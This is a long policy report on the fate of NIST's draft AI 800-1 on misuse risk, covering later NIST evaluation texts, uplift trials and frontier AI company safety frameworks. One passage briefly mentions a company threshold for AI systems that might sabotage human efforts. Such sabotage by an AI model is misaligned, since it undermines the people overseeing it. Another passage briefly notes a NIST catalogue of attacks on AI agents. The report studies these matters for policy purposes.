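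NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and Reuters was using the new name by October 12. Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That month he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar.

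The order changed the government's term for AI but not the range of technology it covers. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term incorporates the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers ordinary prediction software as well as the most capable models. Wiley adds that earlier documents stay as they are unless an agency changes them, so the order did not require NIST to retitle or remove AI 800-1. Kratsios must propose a new legal definition, but Congress would have to pass it for it to replace the existing one.

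Unlike Lutnick's 2025 statement, the order did not reassign the centre's work. The shift towards the White House was the more important change that autumn, and the administration had begun it months before the name changed.

### Money, and a bill to make the centre permanent

The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AP calls the centre "tiny" and reports that staff have left. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre is meant to assess, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

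A bill in the House of Representatives, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, double its budget. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

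Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed two amendments that would have given the centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

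The vote sent the bill to the full House, and Obernolte spoke of getting it "ready for some floor action". It does not appear to have become law. Its text would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and in late November NIST was still using the name CAISSI. Obernolte is also leading a draft with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that would combine the centre's legal status with safety provisions for frontier models and limits on many state AI laws. Tying the centre to the dispute over state laws could make its future depend on a much harder vote.

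A statute would give the centre more protection from sudden changes. It now rests on the Commerce Department's general powers, which is why Lutnick could rewrite its tasks in a press release. The committee also approved bills on subjects close to AI 800-1. One would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI, and another would start a pilot programme on documenting models. Both would revive something the draft recommended, but Roll Call describes no bill that would direct NIST to finish the draft.

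### Did the mission narrow?

The institute's mission narrowed in the range of harms it covered but grew in most other respects. The old institute's draft treated non-consensual sexual images and mass-casualty weapons as parts of one problem, while CAISI's evaluations concern national security. The June 2025 list added foreign AI systems, international competition and the defence of US companies against regulation abroad, and the Action Plan added productivity and data centres.

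CAISI kept working on the harms to which AI 800-1 gave the most space, including biological and cyber misuse. It had access to unreleased models and a taskforce of specialists, and was in some ways better placed to finish the cyber, chemical and biological appendices than the people who began them. The change of remit might explain a shorter AI 800-1, perhaps without the material on sexual images, but it does not explain why there is no new version.

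### Other reasons the draft may have stalled

NIST has not publicly said why it left AI 800-1 unfinished, so every explanation is an inference, although some are based on well-documented facts. An explanation also has to be consistent with when work on the draft stopped, which seems to have been by March 2026.

The documents partly support the view that CAISI preferred testing to guidance. The department's list and the slides both give more space to evaluations than to guidelines. But CAISI kept writing guidelines, most of them about how to measure AI systems, and planned some for developers. This record better fits a narrower preference for technical advice over advice on how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It is a plausible inference that this preference held back AI 800-1, because government advice comes closest to telling a company to slow down when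 it concerns release decisions.

The centre's shortage of money and staff is also documented. In March 2026, NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. Finishing the draft and answering the comments would have been a lot of work for a small office. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the centre found staff for other publications. At most, it forced managers to choose between projects, and they chose other work over the draft. The turnover of directors began in April 2026, too late to be the original cause.

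The draft's political origin may have influenced that choice. Lutnick is on record as hostile to the Biden-era approach, but it is an inference that he or anyone else applied that hostility to AI 800-1. NIST has been willing to update other AI texts from the Biden years, which is evidence against a blanket rejection. However, a text on attacks against AI systems is easier to carry over than one that advises companies to consider delaying a release.

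White House control and secrecy are a better explanation for the later inactivity on AI 800-1 than for the first year. The August 2026 framework gave the administration its own voluntary arrangement for testing models before release, which may have reduced demand for a public guide to release decisions, but the draft had already been idle for more than a year. The Action Plan fits the timing better. It came four months after comments closed, when a third version could still have been in preparation, and it gave a small staff many other tasks. The draft could therefore have stalled without any instruction to abandon it.

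## What has the centre published since, and does it replace the draft?

Since 2025 the centre has written mainly about how to test a model, analyse the results and measure how much the model helps its users. Its newer texts cover these subjects in more detail than AI 800-1. But none of them is a guide to what a developer should do about a worrying result, such as which safeguards to add or whether to delay a release. They can substitute for a good part of the draft's advice on testing, but for much less of the rest.

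### Guidance on running tests

NIST released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30, 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an automated evaluation, software gives them to the model and scores the answers, so a developer can easily repeat the test on every new version.

The draft follows the order in which a tester works, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The tester decides what the evaluation is for and chooses benchmarks to match, then sets up and runs the test, and finally analyses and reports the results. If a company wants to know whether its model can find flaws in software, a multiple-choice test on security terms would be a poor choice, because a model could pass without being able to find a single flaw. The set-up also matters, because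 a model that can run programs and try again after a failure will usually score higher than one that must answer at once.

AI 800-1 had already covered some of this. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to keep test questions out of the training data and to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It also told them to get the best performance they could from the model, for example by adjusting the prompts, adding software tools or training it further. This matters especially for misuse, because an attacker may make the same effort, and testing with less effort would understate the danger.

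NIST wrote AI 800-2 for a broader readership, which includes technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, even companies that only use other firms' models. NIST hopes that better evaluations will also help buyers choose between systems. A tester could apply the same practices to a customer-service assistant or to a model's hacking skills.

NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation and considers them most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. AI 800-1 gave them a similar role as a quick first test. Developers could treat a poor score as a sign that the model lacked the dangerous ability, but were to follow an unclear or worrying result with slower, more precise tests. AI 800-2 is therefore most useful for the first stage of a misuse assessment. In the same notice, the centre said it expected to write guidelines for other types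 of evaluation later.

The consultation on AI 800-2 was also less open than the one on AI 800-1. NIST accepted feedback until March 31 but did not plan to publish it, whereas it had promised to post the relevant comments on AI 800-1.

Two other texts address similar topics. In November 2024, the centre founded an international network of government bodies, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network agreed on a list of key practices for automated evaluations and published it with the questions its members had not settled, as NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* explains.

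The other is AI 200-2, a NIST draft for organisations that want to build their own tests instead of using standard ones. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's aims. Comments closed on October 6, 2026, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates US standards. A developer could use the method to turn a threat profile into a series of tests, but would have to write the profile first.

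The number of texts on evaluation is consistent with the work the White House assigned. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) quotes recommendations to hold meetings at least twice a year on building AI evaluations and to develop new measurement science with its consortium.

### How certain is a test score?

AI 800-3, which NIST published in early 2026, is about the statistics of benchmark results. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly scores 80%, but the uncertainty of that score depends on what the tester wants to know. If only those 100 questions matter, the uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer differently next time. If the questions stand for a whole subject, such as university chemistry, the score also depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. A tester who ignores this second source of uncertainty will report too small a margin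 of error.

NIST proposes that testers use *generalised linear mixed models*, a family of statistical models that can separate these sources of variation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the two together determine p, the probability of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance with one of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers. They also treat the questions as a sample from a larger set and estimate how much their difficulty varies, which shows how far the score might move with different questions.

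NIST illustrated the method with results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The news site Executive Gov adds the condition that the analyst must specify the statistical model correctly. Many evaluators still use simpler methods.

None of the three benchmarks was designed to measure misuse, but the technique is useful for assessing marginal risk. A developer comparing a new model with an older one needs to know whether a gap of, for example, four points on a set of chemistry questions could be due to chance. AI 800-1 told developers to assess the uncertainty in their forecasts and discuss the limits of their tests, but it gave no method for calculating that uncertainty.

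In a list of open research questions, NIST notes that some reports of benchmark results omit error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline, meaning a measure of how well people do on the same task. Misuse assessments need this baseline because the harm depends on what a person could already do without the model.

### The new draft on uplift

NIST is accepting comments until February 22 on SP 2400-801, its November draft on evaluating uplift. Of everything the centre has published since AI 800-1, this draft has the subject closest to the purpose of AI 800-1. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, while a benchmark measures what the model can do by itself. A model may have the knowledge to carry out a procedure, but a novice may not think of the right question or notice a wrong answer.

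Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial. They randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others without it, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups should not differ systematically in skill or motivation.

NIST uses the word "uplift" for productivity as well as misuse. In a March 2026 announcement about a research collaboration, NIST (2026) gave "workforce or productivity uplift" as an example of what it wanted to help people measure. The new draft's title is just as broad. Much of the method is the same for both purposes, since a trial of laboratory novices and a trial of office workers both need random assignment and enough participants. But unlike most productivity trials, a misuse trial also needs a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and rules about who may see the results.

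Recent trials show how hard it will be to write good guidance on this subject. In a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, chatbots did not give novices the expected advantage in laboratory work. A common explanation was that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

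Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, so a developer should be wary of relying on an old trial as evidence that a new model is safe. However, they compared the quality of advice, and a novice with a correct protocol may still fail in the lab.

It is also hard to recruit a control group. In its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, the evaluation group METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think this probably made their estimate of the speed-up too low, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give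 it up. They had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and they could not reliably measure the working time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

In a misuse trial, the same bias would make a model look safer than it is. One solution is to give every participant a model. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

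This design measures the gain over an existing model rather than over no AI at all. For misuse, that gain is close to marginal risk as AI 800-1 defines it, and both measures leave out the combined effect of all the models.

### Did the uplift draft take AI 800-1's number?

Hamin's catalogue of attacks was renumbered from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, which suggests that the new draft, numbered 801, may have the number that AI 800-1 would otherwise have received. NIST might instead have started again at 801 and be numbering new texts in the order they appear. Its next few publications should help to show which is right. If AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 reappear as 802, 803 and 804, NIST is keeping the old order and has given AI 800-1's place to another text. If it uses 802 for something unrelated, it has probably started again, and the number 801 can't be used to infer its plans for the older draft.

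Even if the uplift draft, SP 2400-801, has taken over the number, it would not be a new version of AI 800-1. It has a different title, and its subject was only one part of the earlier draft's advice on measurement. The catalogue of attacks, by contrast, kept its title and subject when its number changed.

The catalogue is relevant to misuse, but it mainly covers the security of AI systems. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes ways to prevent them or limit the damage. The new edition concentrates on attacks on AI agents. In a bulletin that invites comments until December 18, NIST (2026) presents the catalogue's shared vocabulary as groundwork for "future practice guides", which would cover security rather than misuse.

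### A chemistry benchmark

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine the risk that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

DualChem gives evaluators a ready-made test for one of the dangers AI 800-1 described. The draft contained no such test, but its appendix on chemical and biological misuse listed the kinds of ability to look for and suggested who should have access to each. A benchmark score does not determine the access rules, so someone still has to decide whether a model that scores 70%, for example, should be available to everyone, only to people who have proved their identity, or only to approved laboratories.

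The score can also overstate or understate the risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that an inexpensive early benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Attackers also need materials, equipment and a way to deliver a weapon, and controls on those may affect the risk more than a model's knowledge of chemistry does. A low score is reassuring only if the test was at least as easy as what an attacker would have to do and the testers tried hard to get good answers from the model.

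### Incidents and public documentation

AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release, as does Objective 6 of the AI 800-1 draft. According to a NIST summary, it draws on workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges. It is therefore closer to a survey than to a set of instructions. The draft went further and recommended specific steps, such as automated scanning for misuse.

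NIST's cybersecurity staff have also taken up AI incidents. At a workshop on May 14, 2026, more than 400 participants discussed how organisations should handle such incidents, including harm from misuse. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin about the resulting report, lists possible future work: updating the agency's general guidelines on incident response, helping model developers prepare, and clarifying which tasks belong to developers, to companies that deploy models and to users. AI 800-1 already had draft advice on some of these topics.

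*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that in October, NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA's AI security centre released ten voluntary practices for managing incidents that occur while organisations train and evaluate AI agents.

For Objective 7, on disclosure, the nearest substitute is a set of draft templates for public documents about AI models and their training data. NIST wants to make such documents more consistent and easier to compare, and expects the templates to be especially useful to organisations with few resources. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 16, 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. The draft is the first from a pilot programme in which NIST writes early versions of possible standards and consults outsiders on them.

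AI 800-1 did little to make transparency reports comparable. A common format would make them easier to compare, but general documentation of a model does not have to cover the risk of misuse. A company could describe its training data and typical uses without revealing whether its safeguards had failed a red-team test.

### Coverage of the seven objectives

The table compares the objectives of AI 800-1 with later texts from the centre and other parts of NIST. The ratings are based on each text's subject and purpose, as announced by NIST or its partners. A rating of "Partly" can mean several documents, as for Objective 4, or a single related one, as for Objective 5.

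| Objective of AI 800-1 | Later texts | Covered? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | None | Not at all | Forecasts before training, threat profiles |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | None | Not at all | Matching protections to expected abilities |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | SP 2400-102 | Partly | Halting development when theft is too likely |
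| 4. Measure misuse risk | AI 800-2, AI 800-3, SP 2400-801, AI 200-2, DualChem | Partly | Red-team tests of safeguards, links between results and threat profiles |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | SP 2400-102 | Partly | Choosing safeguards to fit the risk, deciding on release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | AI 800-4, workshop report, October 2026 practices | Partly | Scanning for misuse, safe harbours, bounties |
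| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Documentation templates, AI 800-2 on reporting results | Partly | Reports on misuse risk and safeguards, sharing of misuse cases |

The gap on Objective 3 matters less than it seems from the table, because developers have plenty of other advice on protecting model weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute referred them to existing government standards on computer security and secure software, which do not depend on AI 800-1.

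The newer texts contain no such substitute for Objectives 1 and 2, which also weakens their coverage of Objective 4. Testers use threat profiles to decide which abilities to measure and how skilled the participants in a trial should be. Without them, a company might run an excellent trial with novices when the more likely attacker is a trained chemist.

The government's confidential framework of August 2026 may contain newer advice on Objective 5. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. The government handed over 132 pages of records after the Protect Democracy Project sued, but Marcus found that they revealed very little.

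### An uplift trial from measurement to release

A hypothetical example shows how far the newer texts would guide a developer. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It cannot safely have them attempt that procedure, so it chooses a harmless one that requires similar skills. It recruits 200 novices and randomly assigns 100 to work with the model and 100 to use only ordinary internet searches.

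In the group without the model, 20 people succeed. In the group with it, 35 do. The uplift is 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance could account for a good part of the difference, so the company calculates the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one such trial to another:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points

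A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, about 12 points, so it runs from roughly 3 to 27 points. If the company repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. The model probably helps, but the result is compatible with anything from a slight benefit to one that more than doubles the novices' success rate.

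The newer texts are most useful up to this point. The techniques in AI 800-3 show why the company should be careful if it asks each of its 200 people to try five tasks. Someone who is good at one task will probably be good at the others, so treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would make the interval too narrow. A mixed model can allow for differences between people just as it allows for differences between questions. The reporting practices in AI 800-2 would encourage the company to publish the interval along with the 15 points, even though NIST wrote them for benchmarks.

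The company could also report a clear effect or no clear effect from the same performance by the new model, depending on the control group. If the second group had used an older model already on the market and 30 of them had succeeded, the uplift from the new model would be 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18. AI 800-1's focus on marginal risk supports this comparison with the older model.

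The company must then decide whether 15 points is too much. Suppose it had written down before the trial that an uplift above 10 points would require stronger safeguards. The estimate is above that limit, but the lower end of the interval is well below it. A company that acts on the estimate would add the safeguards, while one that waits until the whole interval is above 10 would need about 600 people in each group before adding them, if the success rates stayed the same. A useful threshold therefore has to include a rule about uncertainty as well as a number. Setting the limit in advance, as the Center for AI Policy urged, also keeps the company from choosing 20 points after it has seen the result.

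Only the first of the two drafts of AI 800-1 called for such a threshold. Neither draft would have settled whether 10 points was the right limit, but by following either one, the company would have had to consider that question before it had a result to defend.

AI 800-1 would also have made the company consider what the 15 points meant for actual harm. The stand-in task represents one step in a longer chain. Suppose the model does not help with the remaining steps, and only 2% of the people who complete the first step get through the rest. The chance of completing the whole chain then rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, or from about four successes to about seven among 1,000 people who try. Three more successes would matter little if the harm were petty fraud but would be a disaster if it were a biological weapon, so the company has to consider the severity of the harm as well as the uplift.

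Suppose the company trains the model to refuse such requests and offers full help only to verified laboratories. AI 800-1 recommends that developers collect evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. The company repeats the trial with new participants and the safeguards switched on, and 22 of the 100 people with the model succeed, against 20 without it. The measured uplift has fallen to 2 points, but its interval runs from about −9 to 13, so the company still cannot rule out an uplift above its limit of 10. Novices may also give up after a refusal that a determined attacker would get around, so the company needs a red team as well as a larger trial.

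At this stage the company would turn to AI 800-1 for advice on delaying or changing a release, and then on the public transparency report. NIST's documentation templates could help with the format of the report. But a company could follow AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 fully and measure the uplift well, yet still keep the result private and release the model without any of the safeguards.

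## Do AI companies still cite the draft?

Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, does not mention AI 800-1, NIST or CAISI (the centre's name at the time) in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. No citation by another developer was found either, but that is weaker evidence because only Anthropic's policy and the page where the company announces changes to it were searched in full.

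Policies of this kind, called frontier safety frameworks, explain which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They are an obvious place to cite AI 800-1 because they cover much of the same ground. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

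### What the documents show

The other two leading labs have their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, a month after NIST stopped taking comments on the second draft. It focuses on three capability areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

Companies have also begun to write compliance frameworks because California now requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to meet this requirement and is also a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time of publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect.

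| Document | Version or date | Cites AI 800-1? | First version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | No | September 2023 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Not established | December 2025 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | Not established | 2023 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Not established | May 2026 |
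| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Not established | May 2024 |

"Not established" means that a document may or may not cite the draft. The question is also open for the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, and for the system cards in which developers report on individual models. Only one document is confirmed not to cite the draft, which isn't enough to support a claim about the whole industry.

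The compliance frameworks are probably the most important gap, because a company writing for a regulator has more reason to cite recognised guidance than one explaining its own voluntary policy. Anthropic's compliance framework also overlaps with AI 800-1 on cyber-attacks, which have their own appendix in the NIST draft but are not the subject of any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

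### How much does Anthropic's omission reveal?

Anthropic does not mention NIST in two places where it would have been relevant. It argues that outside bodies should eventually decide whether developers have made an adequate case for the safety of their systems, and that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this sooner, but it does not name any. Its standard for protecting models from well-resourced thieves is a security level defined by the think tank RAND.

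However, Anthropic names few outside sources of any kind in the policy, so its staff could have read AI 800-1 closely without mentioning it. The omission does show that the company does not claim to follow the draft and does not rely on it for a definition or a method.

There is also no sign that Anthropic once cited the draft and later removed the reference. The policy includes a changelog that goes back to 2023, and Anthropic (2026) explains many of the same changes in more detail on its updates page. Neither mentions NIST. This is good evidence that the draft was not among the company's stated reasons for changing its policy, but weaker evidence that no earlier version cited it.

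Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists CAISI, alongside METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, among the organisations that have tested the company's models. It presents CAISI as a tester and not as a source of advice, which fits the change in the centre's work since 2025.

### Experts are a separate audience

Specialists in AI policy used the draft while NIST was working on it. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, sent detailed comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft in 2024. The institute had also cited outside research in that draft, including GovAI's work on sharing information about models and giving outside researchers access to them, and METR's work on how far a model can improve after training.

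A comment or citation from these groups shows that people who study AI risk took the text seriously, but not that any developer changed how it tests or releases a model. Reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would be better evidence of company practice. It is unclear whether the Forum's reports or recent research papers cite AI 800-1, and even a citation from the Forum would not show that any member had adopted the advice.

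### Do companies set thresholds in advance?

A company can follow a recommendation without citing it. One way to test for this is to check whether companies decide beforehand how much risk is too much, which NIST advised in the first draft but dropped from the second.

Anthropic sets four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two cover AI systems that might sabotage human efforts and AI that automates research.

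Google DeepMind takes a similar approach, identifying levels of ability at which a model would need extra protections. It says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it has procedures for detecting when a model reaches such a level and that it prepares mitigation plans ahead of time.

Both companies therefore do part of what the first draft recommended. However, they set thresholds for *capability*, meaning what a model can do, whereas the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for thresholds of *risk*. A risk threshold is the amount of expected harm a company will accept, after allowing for its safeguards and for how many people might attempt an attack. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and stay below the risk threshold if the company's safeguards are good enough.

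In this respect the frameworks are closer to the second draft, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to "map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations". Anthropic has a table that does almost exactly this. The match doesn't show that Anthropic copied NIST, because the company's first policy came out 16 months before the second draft and, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, already paired levels of capability with the protections each would require. When NIST dropped its risk thresholds, it moved towards what companies were already doing.

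The thresholds for weapons also leave a lot to judgement. The policy sets no fixed limit, such as a 10-percentage-point rise in a novice's success rate, for what counts as "significantly" helping. Anthropic says it cannot yet give very specific details of which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The threshold for automated AI research is the most precise. One way for a model to cross it is to help double the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Fitting two years of that progress into one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and says the threshold has been hard to put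 into practice, which suggests why the other thresholds are vague.

Anthropic also revised the higher weapons threshold in May 2026. The first draft allowed for such changes, since the institute told developers to keep refining their thresholds. But a limit is a weaker check if the company can rewrite it, and the Center for AI Policy had worried that companies might choose a limit after seeing the results. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing each new version with a record of the changes, so outsiders can see that a threshold has changed and ask whether a new model prompted it.

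Commitments about what to do after a model crosses a threshold have changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. NIST had similarly told developers in its first draft to consider not building a model they could not protect.

In February 2026 Anthropic made that commitment conditional. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is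 contained.

### Do they publish their test results?

Disclosure is a better match. In both drafts, NIST recommended a regular public transparency report, and OpenAI and Anthropic each promise something similar.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model and lists six earlier releases where it did so, including GPT-4o and o1. It also introduces separate reports on safeguards, which an internal group reviews before recommending whether a model is safe enough to release. These reports resemble the record that NIST wanted developers to keep of why they judged a release acceptable.

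Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and has added a broader Risk Report, due every three to six months. For each threat, the company says which models the report covers, what the tests found, which protections are in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. It must also report where its protections differed from what it had previously described. NIST's transparency report had no comparable check.

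Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report leaves out some of what NIST wanted, such as a description of the training data relevant to misuse and precautions for companies that build on its models. Anthropic may cover these subjects in system cards or elsewhere.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. NIST had warned about this kind of shortcoming three months earlier. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

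Independent scrutiny of the reports is more limited. In the first draft, the institute wanted developers to inform people who were independent of the company and free to disclose its failings. Anthropic requires that outside reviewing organisations have no financial interest in the company and that their staff have no close personal ties there. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and publish their comments.

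However, the policy requires such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not require a review, even if Anthropic had removed most of the evidence from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review in other cases.

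### A different view of marginal risk

Anthropic differs most clearly from AI 800-1 on marginal risk, which is NIST's focus. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk from its models as well, and to say when that risk is significant even if the company's own contribution to it is small.

Marginal risk can be much lower than absolute risk. Suppose criminals would use a new model in 32 serious attacks a year, but would have carried out 30 of them anyway with a rival's model. The absolute risk is 32 attacks a year, and the marginal risk is two.

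Anthropic allows marginal arguments but makes them harder to use. If it relies partly on one to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its abilities and protections with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve themselves.

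For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Measuring against a fixed year shows the total increase in danger, whereas NIST's baseline rises as stronger models come onto the market.

### Why similar practice does not prove influence

The draft's endnotes show that NIST based it partly on what companies were already doing. NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic when it recommended a list of threat profiles. It cited policies from companies including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in its advice on monitoring. It also cited OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it recommended publishing test results. A company that publishes its results today may therefore be continuing an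 existing practice rather than following the draft.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also cited OpenAI's system card for o1 and Anthropic's October 2024 policy update. It suggested that developers align their transparency reports with promises companies had already made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

Companies and NIST also had sources in common. Both NIST drafts cite RAND's work on securing model weights, and Anthropic uses RAND's security levels in its policy. If a developer and NIST give similar advice about theft, both may have taken it from RAND. Google DeepMind says only that its framework draws on "the broader conversation" about such policies, which is too general to identify any one source.

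The three leading labs all had a framework before NIST published its first draft in July 2024, so the draft cannot have inspired the basic idea. It could still have influenced later versions. Anthropic's October 2024 revision is a reasonable place to look for that influence, because it came less than three months after the draft.

One plan from that month does resemble NIST's advice to scan cheaply for misuse and then check what the scan picks up. Anthropic described a system in which a small, inexpensive model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The timing is consistent with NIST having influenced the plan, but the idea is an obvious way to save money, and NIST had itself cited companies' existing monitoring policies. In the changelog, Anthropic credits its new way of judging capabilities and safeguards to another source, the *safety case*, which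 is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Another change in the same revision went against NIST's advice to leave a margin of safety. Anthropic's earlier policy had included a related measure, a sixfold buffer meant to leave room for a model to grow more capable before it reached a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed number with informal estimates, because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

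## Do laws and other standards rely on it?

No law appears to name AI 800-1. California and New York require large AI developers to explain how they use national standards, but neither state specifies which ones. A developer could cite the draft or one of NIST's finished texts.

### How voluntary advice gains legal force

NIST's advice is voluntary, but legislators can give it legal force by referring to it in a statute. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's finished generative AI profile (AI 600-1) or another recognised framework.

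A legislature could also name a draft in a statute, but the rule would then depend on a text that the agency might rewrite or abandon. If a statute mentions only a general category, such as "recognised" frameworks, a company relying on a draft has to argue that the draft qualifies.

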